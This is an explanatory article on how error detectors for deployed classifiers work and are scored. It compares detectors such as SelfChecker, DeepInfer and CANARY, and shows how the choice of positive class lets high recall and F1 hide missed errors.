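# Evaluating error detectors for deployed classifiers: recall, F1 and runtime overhead across models and datasets

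## What does an error detector do, and how is it scored?

An error detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning classifier and predicts whether each of the classifier's outputs is correct. The classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling an image "cat" or "truck". Even a highly accurate classifier gets some inputs wrong, and in use nobody has the right answer for each input, nor does the label show whether it is correct. The probability that the classifier gives its label only partly helps to identify errors. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, trained a common image network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that 75% of its wrong predictions had a probability above 70%.

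### From one input to an alarm

The same paper introduces a detector called SelfChecker and contains an example that is easy to follow from start to finish. A small network for reading handwritten digits receives an image of a 6 and outputs "1". SelfChecker compares the image's features at each of the network's three inner layers with the features of the training images, and works out which digit each layer's features most resemble. For this image the three results are 1, 6 and 6. Only one layer in three agrees with the output, a share of 0.33, and SelfChecker raises an alarm when the share falls below 0.5. For an image of a 3 that the network read correctly, the layers gave 3, 3 and 2. The share was 0.67, so there was no alarm. (The full system chooses which layers to count for each class, and runs a second check before an alarm stands.)

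What happens after an alarm depends on the system around the classifier. The simplest response is to give no answer. Often the system passes the case to a person instead, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that this still saves time as long as people have to decide only a small number of cases. Software engineers tend to think of a fallback. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes a "supervisor" whose alarm starts a healing procedure that brings the system to a safe state.

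For cars and robots, the fallback can be a simpler controller, a human driver, emergency braking or a backup sensor. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey these options and warn that a driver may not take over fast enough and that an emergency stop on a highway can itself cause a crash. They also observe that most studies of monitoring don't examine what happens after the alarm. The scores in those studies therefore measure how well alarms match errors, but not whether anyone ends up safer.

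### Labels before deployment, none after

Developers build a detector in an offline phase, when they have the trained classifier and labelled data to check every output against. For SelfChecker on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used 40,000 training images to record what the features of each class look like, and 10,000 validation images to choose which layers to rely on. A classifier makes few mistakes on its training data, so a detector that has to learn from those mistakes may have few examples.

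At run time, the detector has no labels. It has the input, the classifier's output and internal values, and whatever it stored during the offline phase. Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, found this two-phase workflow in all three detectors they compared. They concluded that because a detector encodes the data its developers had, it applies mainly to new inputs that follow the same distribution.

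A benchmark simulates the run-time phase with another set of labelled data, the test set. The detector predicts whether each output is wrong without access to the labels. The evaluators then use the labels to count how often the detector's predictions were right.

### A score and a verdict

Most detectors compute a confidence score, which is higher when the output looks more trustworthy, before they produce a verdict. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that, for an input x with score g(x) and a threshold τ, the system accepts the output if g(x) ≥ τ and filters it out otherwise. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses the same rule. In the digit example, 0.33 and 0.67 are scores, 0.5 is the threshold, and the alarm is the verdict.

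The score determines which outputs would raise alarms first, and the threshold determines how many do. Two scores can rank outputs differently even when they are computed from the same probabilities. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example with two images and three classes. The classifier assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to the first image, and 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 to the second, so it predicts class 1 for both. One common confidence score is the highest probability, which is larger for the first image (0.60 against 0.55). Another is the gap between the top two probabilities, which is larger for the second (0.32 against 0.21). A detector that raises an alarm when the highest probability is below 0.58 would therefore flag only the second image, while one that raises an alarm when the gap is below 0.25 would flag only the first.

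Some measures evaluate how a detector's scores order the inputs, and these need no threshold. Recall, precision and F1 are computed from the detector's verdicts, so an F1 figure depends on both the score and the threshold, which is usually chosen on the validation data. The way thresholds are chosen can differ within one comparison. When Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other detectors, they tuned the thresholds of Dissector and ConfidNet to give the highest F1 on validation data, but ran SelfOracle at a preset value of 0.05.

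Other tools return only a verdict, sometimes with a third option, "uncertain". Pinconschi and colleagues counted every "uncertain" as an alarm, meaning a prediction that the output was incorrect, and a different choice would have changed the figures.

### The four cells and five measures

Once the labels are back, every output falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented test of 1,000 inputs, 100 of which the classifier gets wrong:

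| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Classifier right | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means a classifier error, since errors are what the detector is there to find. A true positive is an error that raised an alarm, and a false negative is an error that slipped through. The usual measures all come from these four counts:

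| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30 / 900 = 0.033 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 90 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120 / 190 = 0.63 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 51,000 / 85,855 = 0.59 |

Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of errors that the detector catches. A detector can reach a recall of 1 by raising an alarm on every output, but its false alarm rate is then also 1, so papers usually report the two together. Precision matters most to whoever answers the alarms, because false alarms waste their time. In the example, one alarm in three is false.

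F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision. F1 does not include the 870 true negatives.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells and runs from −1 to 1. For any detector that does better than chance, it is the geometric mean of two differences. The first is recall minus the false alarm rate, which is how much more likely an alarm is on an error than on a correct output (0.567 here). The second is precision minus the error rate among outputs that raised no alarm, which is how much more likely an error is with an alarm than without one (0.667 − 0.044 = 0.623). If the same 90 alarms fell at random, about 9 would land on errors and 81 on correct outputs. Both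 differences and MCC would then be about zero, while F1 would still be 0.09. When a detector alarms on everything or on nothing, the MCC formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to report 0.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, tie these rates to consequences by treating a missed error as a loss of safety and a false alarm as a loss of availability, the system's ability to do its job. In the invented test, the detector removes errors amounting to 6% of all inputs ("safety gain"), leaves errors amounting to 4% ("residual hazard") and interrupts 3% of inputs unnecessarily ("availability cost"). Safety gain divided by the error rate is recall, and availability cost divided by the accuracy is the false alarm rate. They also point out that the weakness of this kind of scoring is that it counts every error equally,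 even though reading a "stop" sign as "speed limit 30" is far worse than reading a 30 limit as a 20.

Counts from a real experiment are similar to the invented ones. Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images. They counted 1,251 true positives, 704 false negatives, 239 false positives and 7,806 true negatives. These counts give a recall of 64.0%, a false alarm rate of 3.0%, a precision of 84.0%, an F1 of 72.6% and an MCC of 0.68.

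### Which outcome counts as positive

Studies differ in which outcome they count as positive, and the choice changes F1 a great deal. Xiao and colleagues count errors as positive, and warn that their figures for ConfidNet differ from those in ConfidNet's own paper because that paper counts correct predictions as positive. Jaeger and colleagues also treat correct predictions as positive in their basic confusion matrix. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count accepted correct outputs as true positives, but they compute recall by dividing by all the ordinary inputs, including those the classifier got wrong, so recall can reach 1 only if the classifier is perfect.

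Applying the three definitions to the two sets of counts above gives the following:

| What F1 counts as a hit | Invented detector | SelfChecker, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| An error that raises an alarm | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| A correct output that raises no alarm | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| The same, with recall taken over all inputs | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The two detectors swap places between the rows even though their verdicts are the same. SelfChecker has the higher F1 when errors are the positive class and the lower F1 when correct outputs are, largely because the classifier it checks is right less often (80% of the time, against 90% for the other). An F1 figure is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which class is positive.

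This confusion can arise even when one study intends to follow another. DeepInfer, a detector for tabular data, claims to use SelfChecker's metrics, but Pinconschi and colleagues found that its published counts of correct and incorrect outputs seemed to be swapped between tables. They treated errors as the positive class and chose MCC as their main measure because it stays the same when the two classes are swapped. MCC is 0.59 for the invented detector and 0.68 for SelfChecker, whichever class is positive. If a paper reports all four cells of the confusion matrix, a reader can recalculate any of its metrics with errors as the positive class.

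### One task under several names

These differences exist partly because several research communities arrived at the same task separately. The oldest line of work is classification with a reject option, now called selective classification. Hendrickx and colleagues date it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) credits the basic definition to a 1957 paper by Chow. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the trade-off between risk and coverage (how many outputs the system accepts) in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks in 2017, using the highest class probability as the score. This community judges the classifier and the detector together, by the error rate among accepted outputs.

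Research on misclassification detection, or failure prediction, evaluates the detector alone by measuring how well its score separates correct outputs from errors. Runtime monitoring grew out of fault-tolerant engineering, where a small, simple component monitors a complicated one. Ferreira and colleagues list "checkers", "guardian agents" and "safety bags" among the names for that component.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, the split persists largely out of habit, and the metrics reinforce it. Some detectors require retraining the classifier, which changes the set of errors to be detected. The standard protocol in misclassification detection cannot compare these detectors fairly with ones that leave the classifier unchanged, so papers on them appeared in other venues and compared them with other methods. Jaeger and colleagues name three closely similar methods that nobody had compared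 before their study.

Out-of-distribution detection and hardware-fault detection share much of this vocabulary but have different targets. An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the classifier gets them right, so it is scored as correct when it accepts an ordinary image that the classifier mislabels. A hardware-fault detector looks for corruption such as a flipped bit in memory. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) reports up to about 96% precision and 98% recall, but in its image-classification tests an "error" is a departure from the network's own fault-free output, even if that output was wrong.

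## How do the main detectors work, and what must each compute at run time?

Detectors have no labels at run time, so they must use other evidence to judge whether a prediction is wrong. Using the class probabilities requires the least extra computation because the classifier has already produced them. Other detectors run the classifier several times, train a second model, compare the input with stored training examples, or derive limits on the input from the classifier's weights. The type of evidence largely determines what developers must prepare beforehand and how much computation the detector adds to each classification.

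### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

A neural network classifier usually ends with a layer that computes one number per class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, the network's penultimate features. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_C into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Softmax converts logits of 3, 2 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The classifier outputs the first class, and the confidence score is that class's probability, 0.71, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

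Entropy uses all the class probabilities. It equals −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C), which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence. With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises, so entropy and MSP rank all inputs in the same order. With three or more classes, the orders can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 have a higher MSP than 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but their entropy is also higher (0.93 against 0.72) because the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two classes.

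Shin and Kim list several other scores, including MaxLogit, Energy, Doctor and GEN, that can rank inputs differently but use no information beyond the logits.

All of these scores are easy to add to an existing classifier because they use only its output and require storing only a threshold, which developers normally set on labelled validation data. Computing a score takes a few operations per class, far less computation than running the network.

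### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

A single set of probabilities can't show whether a slightly different network would have given another answer. Monte Carlo dropout tests this with one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

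1. The system passes the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units switched off.
2. It averages the T sets of probabilities.
3. It computes a confidence score from the average, or from how much the T predictions differ.

The last choice matters because an average can hide disagreement between passes. Suppose a two-class model gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on one pass and 0.1 on another. The average is 0.5, the same as if both passes had given 0.5. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual passes, distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 when the passes disagree and 0 when both give 0.5.

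The method needs a network with dropout layers, and it needs labels only to set the threshold. It stores no training examples. It takes roughly as much computation as T runs of the classifier, although the system can compute the layers before the first dropout layer just once because their values are the same in every run.

An ensemble uses M separate networks, trained from different random starting weights, instead of the random switching. It runs all of them on each input and combines their probabilities in the same way. Training, storage and run-time computation all grow about M-fold, though the networks can run in parallel if the hardware allows.

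Averaging can change the predicted label as well as the confidence, so it can change which predictions are errors. To check a fixed classifier, a developer can keep the classifier's label and use that label's average probability as the confidence score.

### ConfidNet: learning the true class's probability

A detector can also learn to recognise errors from labelled examples. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier gives a photo of a dog the probabilities 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", MSP is 0.70 but the true class probability is 0.25. When the classifier is right, the two are equal.

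The true class probability would be a very good confidence score. The output must be correct if this probability is above 0.5, because no other class can have a higher probability. The output must be wrong if it is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, because the highest of C probabilities is at least 1/C. The output can be correct or wrong if the probability is between these values.

Calculating the true class probability requires the correct label, which the detector lacks at run time. ConfidNet, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, uses a new network to estimate this probability instead. Developers freeze the part of the classifier that extracts features and train the new network on the training set. At run time, the new network estimates the probability for each input, and a low estimate raises an alarm.

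ConfidNet therefore needs labelled training data and access to the classifier's features, and it has to store the second network's weights. At run time, the added computation is that of running the second network. Its main difficulty is that the classifier makes few errors on the training data. A classifier that gets 99.5% of 40,000 images right leaves only 200 errors to learn from. Xiao and colleagues blame this shortage for ConfidNet's limited performance in their tests, since a network can easily memorize a few errors without learning what they have in common.

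Dissector and SelfOracle, the other two detectors compared with SelfChecker, also train extra models. Dissector adds small classifiers on top of several internal layers and checks their class probabilities against the final output. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor, which makes it closer to an out-of-distribution detector.

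### SelfChecker: comparing each layer with the training data

SelfChecker detects errors without training another network. Xiao and colleagues based it on a finding by Kaya and colleagues that a network sometimes reaches the right answer at an inner layer but changes it to a wrong one by the final layer, as with the handwritten 6 in the earlier example.

To find the class that a layer's values resemble most, SelfChecker uses kernel density estimation. For each layer and class, it records the layer's values for the training images of that class, places a small bell curve on each one and averages the curves. For m recorded values x₁ … x_m, the density at a new value x is

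f(x) = (1 / mh) × [K((x − x₁) / h) + … + K((x − x_m) / h)]

where K is the bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a layer consists of a single neuron, whose recorded values are 1 and 2 for two cats and 4 and 5 for two trucks. A new image gives 2.5. With h = 1, the density is 0.24 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck", so the layer's inferred class is "cat". Real layers have many neurons. SelfChecker shortens the list by averaging over the image in convolutional layers and by dropping neurons whose values hardly vary.

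Some layers are misleading, so developers choose which ones to use before deployment. For each class, SelfChecker takes the validation images that the classifier assigned to that class, tries every combination of layers, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 (with errors as the positive class). The number of combinations is 2^L − 1 for L layers, which is 255 for 8 layers and more than a million for 20. Xiao and colleagues tested the value of this search on a VGG-16 network that made 625 errors on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

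| Layers used | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by validation F1 | 317 | 329 | 49.9% |
| All layers | 209 | 230 | 39.3% |
| A random choice of the same size | 280 | 482 | 40.4% |

At run time, the selected layers vote as in the digit example. The paper is inconsistent about ties. In the text, the share must be below 0.5 to raise an initial alarm, but in the pseudocode a share of exactly 0.5 also raises one.

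A second vote, the "boosting" step, then confirms or overturns the result. For this vote, developers have already chosen a set of layers and a weight for every pair of predicted class and possible true class. The weights reflect how common each confusion is (a network may often misclassify a 1 as a 7 but rarely as a 2). The class with the highest weighted vote becomes SelfChecker's suggestion. SelfChecker cancels an initial alarm if the suggestion matches the classifier's output, and raises an alarm if the suggestion differs and there was no initial alarm.

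The second vote makes SelfChecker raise far fewer false alarms. For ResNet-20, another network on Fashion-MNIST, this boosting step cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while errors caught fell only from 402 to 376 out of 726. F1 rose from 55% to 63%.

SelfChecker needs labelled training and validation data, access to the classifier's inner layers, and a store of training features. Its run-time computation grows with the size of that store, because its formula requires one bell-curve calculation per layer for every training image, counting all classes together. With 40,000 training images and the eight-layer network that Xiao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, that comes to 320,000 calculations per input, each over many neurons. They suggest processing the classes in parallel to reduce the delay.

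Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues later extended the design as SelfChecker++ in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*. When an input raises an alarm, a generative network produces a similar image that fits the training data better, and the classifier labels the new image to suggest an alternative answer. Only inputs that raise an alarm need this extra computation.

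### Prophecy: rules over neuron values

Prophecy also makes each layer vote, but it replaces the stored training features with short rules. Earlier researchers used it to explain, test and repair networks, and Pinconschi and colleagues first used it to detect errors. Its rules have the form "if σ(X) holds, then P(F(X)) holds", where σ is a condition on the values of some neurons for the input X, and P is a statement about the network's output F(X), here either that it is correct or that it is incorrect.

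To find the rules, developers run the classifier on labelled data and mark each output as right or wrong. Prophecy then trains a decision tree for each layer to predict the mark from that layer's neuron values. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it is a rule, such as "if neuron 4 is at most 0.3 and neuron 9 is above 1.2, the output is incorrect".

At run time, the neuron values match exactly one rule in each tree, so each layer produces one verdict. Prophecy takes the majority verdict and counts a tie as "uncertain". Pinconschi and colleagues applied it to the dense layers (where each neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer) and the activation layers. For image networks, they used only the layers in the final classification part.

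Prophecy needs labels and access to neuron values, but it stores only the trees. It also adds little computation at run time, since each layer requires only a few comparisons along one path of its tree. But like ConfidNet, it learns directly from the classifier's errors and works less well when there are few of them. Pinconschi and colleagues suspected that the imbalance between errors and correct predictions caused Prophecy's poor result on their image classifier, and balancing the training data improved the result considerably.

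### DeepInfer: limits on the input features

DeepInfer needs no examples of errors. In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) based it on the "weakest precondition" from program verification, which is the least demanding condition on a program's input that guarantees a given result. For the program y = x + 3 and the result y ≥ 10, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 7.

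DeepInfer treats each layer of a network as a small program. It starts with a condition on the final output (at least 0.95 in the experiments) and works backwards through the layers, converting the condition on each layer's output into one on its input, until it reaches the input features. A layer usually has no exact inverse because many different inputs can produce the same output, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares solution. For a layer with weights W and bias b, the published rule converts "output ≥ n" into "input ≥ γn − b", where γ is the least-squares inverse of W.

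Suppose a toy network adds three features and a bias of 0.6, then applies the sigmoid function to get an output between 0 and 1. An output of 0.95 requires a total of about 3 before the sigmoid. The least-squares inverse divides this total equally among the features, giving 1 each. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.4, so DeepInfer's condition is that each feature should be at least 0.4.

This condition does not guarantee the result. If all three features are 0.4, the total is 1.8 and the output is 0.86. An exact calculation would subtract the bias before dividing, giving a limit of (3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Even that is stricter than necessary, because the three features only need to add up to at least 2.4. The values 3, 0 and 0 meet this requirement and give an output of 0.97, yet they break two of the three limits. The published rule also keeps the direction of the inequality when a weight is negative,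 where an exact solution would reverse it. DeepInfer's limits are better understood as rough indicators than as proven preconditions, and only experiments can show how well they predict errors.

DeepInfer next compares violations of the limits with their usual frequency:

1. Developers count how many validation inputs violate each feature's limit. In the toy example, suppose 100 validation inputs violate the three limits 20, 30 and 10 times. The mean is 20, or 0.2 per input.
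2. A new input has the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. It violates only the second limit, so one feature is above the mean (1 > 0.2) and two are below it (0 < 0.2). More features are below than above, and the verdict is "correct".
3. Another input has the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Two features are now above the mean and one is below, so the verdict is "incorrect".
4. With an even number of features, the two groups can be equal, and the verdict is then "uncertain".

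The example simplifies the published procedure in two ways. The pseudocode does not divide the mean by the number of validation inputs, so a single input's count of 0 or 1 could never exceed a mean of 20. Its decision rules also require the mean to lie between the two feature counts, which leaves some combinations without a verdict. The example therefore follows the paper's explanation in words. On this reading, any mean between 0 and 1 per input would give the same verdicts.

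Requiring an output of at least 0.95 can also exclude confident, correct predictions. The networks in the experiments distinguish two classes, and in a network with a single sigmoid output, a value near 0 can be such a prediction for the other class.

To prepare DeepInfer, developers need the classifier's weights and a set of validation inputs, but not their labels. They store one set of limits per feature and the mean. The backward calculation happens once, before deployment, and is mostly matrix multiplication. The run-time check takes about one comparison per feature and uses neither the classifier's inner layers nor its output. But the rules cover only fully connected layers with certain activation functions. To run DeepInfer on images, Pinconschi and colleagues had to skip layers the tool could not handle and set the limits at an inner layer, so their check also needs that layer's values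 at run time.

### TrustScore: distance to the nearest classes

TrustScore, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the distance from an input to the nearest labelled training examples of the predicted class and to those of the closest other class, then divides the second distance by the first. If the predicted class is 2 units away and the closest other class is 6 units away, the score is 3. If the distances are 5 and 4, the score is 0.8, which suggests that another label would fit better. The distance can use the raw inputs or, as in most work on images, the network's features.

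The method needs labelled training examples and, when it works with features, access to the layer that produces them. It must store examples of every class, because any class could be the closest alternative. Xiao and colleagues regard the neighbour search as its main weakness, since it requires a lot of computation for large datasets and complex models.

### Why many distances repeat what MSP already knows

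Distance to stored examples often repeats the information in MSP, because training pushes the features of different classes apart mostly in the directions that the final layer uses to compute its logits. If an image's features lie halfway between those of typical cats and typical dogs, its distances to the two classes are similar, so TrustScore is low, near 1. The logits for "cat" and "dog" are also similar, so MSP is low as well.

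Shin and Kim measured this overlap on several backbones, the trained networks on which classifiers are built. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, distance to examples of the predicted class, used alone, gave an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distance to the whole training set. When they combined each distance with MSP, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points on every backbone, because MSP already contained nearly all of the class information behind the class-based distance's advantage.

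A detector's result on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it would add to MSP. The original evaluations of SelfChecker and DeepInfer didn't compare them with MSP, and neither did Pinconschi and colleagues, so their results can't show how many of the same errors MSP would have flagged. The early layers that SelfChecker uses may well hold different information, but testing that would require combining SelfChecker with MSP.

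Shin and Kim also give a geometric reason to expect useful information outside MSP. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features, while MSP is a single number, so from any given point there are 767 independent directions in which a small movement has no first-order effect on MSP. As they acknowledge, this shows only that other information could exist. The same argument applies to any smooth single-number score, including a distance, and most of the 767 directions may have nothing to do with errors.

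### CANARY: combining MSP with the leftover features

CANARY is Shin and Kim's attempt to add only what MSP lacks. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows:

1. Before deployment, developers collect the penultimate features of the training images that the classifier got right. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these features vary most.
2. CANARY removes the top 512 directions from each feature vector and keeps the rest, called the residual. For ViT-B/16 the residual has 256 numbers.
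3. At run time it measures the distance from the new input's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored residuals of the predicted class.
4. It converts this distance into a percentile. The value s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images that were further from their own neighbours. CANARY converts MSP in the same way into a value s_m, so both numbers run from 0 to 1 and higher means more typical of a correct output.
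5. It combines the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. Developers choose the weight w on ordinary validation data, by maximizing AUROC on one half and checking the result on the other.

Suppose w is 0.8, the value that Shin and Kim found for two of their five main backbones. Image A has an unremarkable MSP (s_m = 0.60), but its residual is further from its neighbours than those of 98% of correctly classified images (s_r = 0.02). Image B has s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50. MSP alone would rank A as more trustworthy, but CANARY scores A at −1.19 and B at −0.87, so A would raise an alarm first.

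CANARY uses neighbour distance instead of fitting a normal distribution because the shape of the residuals depends on the backbone. The residuals were close to normally distributed on ViT-B/16 but had far more extreme values on the convolutional networks, and no single formula suited both. Neighbour distance was the best or nearly the best on every backbone.

When Shin and Kim varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on the five main backbones. They argue that a detector avoids repeating MSP only if it removes the main directions, but the overlap seems to do little harm once the two scores are combined. The practical benefit of removing the top 512 directions is that each stored image takes up 256 numbers instead of 768.

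Comparing an input with its predicted class was more useful than comparing it with the whole training set, though the average gain was small. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the class-based distance improved on MSP for every backbone. The distance to the whole training set helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than MSP alone.

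CANARY needs labelled training and validation data and access to the penultimate features. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB on ViT-B/16. At run time, it performs about 1.3 million arithmetic operations per input. This number stays low because CANARY searches only the predicted class, whereas SelfChecker and TrustScore have to consider every class. CANARY uses the classifier's errors only to set the weight w, while ConfidNet has to fit a whole network to them. Shin and Kim report that CANARY almost never ranked errors worse than MSP did.

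The score still misses some confident errors. If all of an image's features are typical of the wrong class, its MSP is high and its residual is close to those of correctly classified examples, so neither part of the score would flag the error.

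## Why can high recall and F1 hide missed errors?

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer, the detector that derives limits on the input features from a network's weights, on 29 small networks that make yes-or-no predictions from four tabular datasets: Pima Diabetes, House Price, Bank Customer and German Credit. On what they call high-accuracy models, they reported an average recall of 0.98 and an average F1 of 0.84 for DeepInfer, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. They didn't list the models behind these averages, but they published the full confusion matrix for every model, and these matrices show that DeepInfer missed most of the errors.

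### Scoring well without raising an alarm

The German Credit model GC1 was right on 198 of its 200 test inputs and wrong on 2. For DeepInfer, the table lists 198 true positives, 2 false positives and nothing in the other two cells. Errors can't be the positive class here, because there were only two of them. A true positive must be a correct output that DeepInfer accepted, and a false positive must be an error that it accepted. DeepInfer therefore raised no alarm on this model and missed both errors. Its recall was 1.00 and its F1 was 0.99. (The columns that Pinconschi and colleagues suspected of being swapped make sense on this reading.)

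With correct outputs as the positive class, the true negatives that F1 ignores are the errors that the detector caught.

A few more rows from the same table, with F1 recalculated in the last column, show the effect:

| Model | Outputs right / wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Published recall | Published F1 | F1 with errors as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC1 | 198 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
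| GC5 | 198 / 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 |
| GC8 | 198 / 2 | 1 | 56 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| GC3 | 198 / 2 | 1 | 126 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| PD1 (Pima Diabetes) | 119 / 34 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| HP1 (House Price) | 147 / 145 | 18 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| BM1 (Bank Customer) | 1,072 / 1,044 | 60 | 85 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

On GC5, DeepInfer raised five alarms, all false, and missed both errors, yet its published F1 is 0.98. On HP1, 18 of its 20 alarms were right, but its published F1 is only 0.69. Seven of the 29 rows (PD2, PD3, PD4, HP3, BM11, GC1 and GC4) have no alarms, and all have a recall of 1.00.

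It is easy to work out what a detector that never raises an alarm must score. Suppose the classifier has accuracy a and correct outputs are the positive class. Among N outputs, the silent detector has aN true positives, (1 − a)N false positives and no false negatives. Its recall is 1, its precision is a, and

F1 = 2aN / (2aN + (1 − a)N) = 2a / (1 + a)

For PD1, a is 119/153, or 0.778, so the silent detector's F1 is 0.875. DeepInfer's published F1 on that model is 0.87 (0.874 when calculated from the counts).

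With errors as the positive class, silence gives a recall and an F1 of 0. The easy way to score is then to raise an alarm on everything, which gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2e / (1 + e), where e is the error rate. This formula rewards the trick only when errors are common:

| Error rate | Never alarm, correct outputs positive | Always alarm, errors positive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
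| 22% | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that these are the best scores a detector with no information can get. If it labels c of n items positive at random, and a share b of all items is actually positive, its expected F1 is 2cb / (bn + c). This increases with c, so the detector maximizes its expected F1 by labeling everything positive.

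Their work also shows how the choice of positive class can change a detector's behavior as well as its score. If a detector outputs accurate probabilities, it maximizes F1 by labeling an item positive when its probability is at least half of the best achievable F1. If correct outputs are positive and the best F1 is 0.96, the detector accepts any output with at least a 48% chance of being correct, so it raises an alarm only when the chance of an error exceeds 52%. If errors are positive and the best F1 is 0.60, it raises an alarm when the chance of an error is at least 30%. DeepInfer doesn't tune its threshold this way, but several other detectors do, and a developer who tunes one for F1 with correct outputs as positive will get fewer alarms than if errors were positive.

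### What DeepInfer's own counts show

Averaged over all 29 rows, the silent detector would have an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for DeepInfer. DeepInfer scores clearly higher only on HP1 and HP2, two rows where its counts are identical. It ties with the silent detector on the seven silent rows and, to four decimal places, on HP4, and scores lower on the other 19.

Recall needs a similar comparison, with the share of errors that the detector accepts. On average, DeepInfer accepted 87.2% of a model's correct outputs and 87.1% of its errors, so an accepted output was hardly more likely to be correct than any other. Ahmed and colleagues reported the second figure for each model as the false positive rate (1.00 for GC1), but left it out of the abstract. With correct outputs as the positive class, the false positive rate is the share of errors that the detector misses, so a safety engineer would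 want to see it first.

As separate evidence that DeepInfer's limits are informative, they reported a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated limits and the number of wrong predictions. Correlating the 29 pairs of totals in their table gives 0.89. But the published correlation mostly reflects differences in test set size. Bank Customer has 2,116 test inputs with 28 features each, and each of its models produced thousands of violations and about a thousand errors. The other datasets have at most 292 test inputs and produced far fewer of both. Among the 12 Bank Customer models alone, the correlation is about −0.4.

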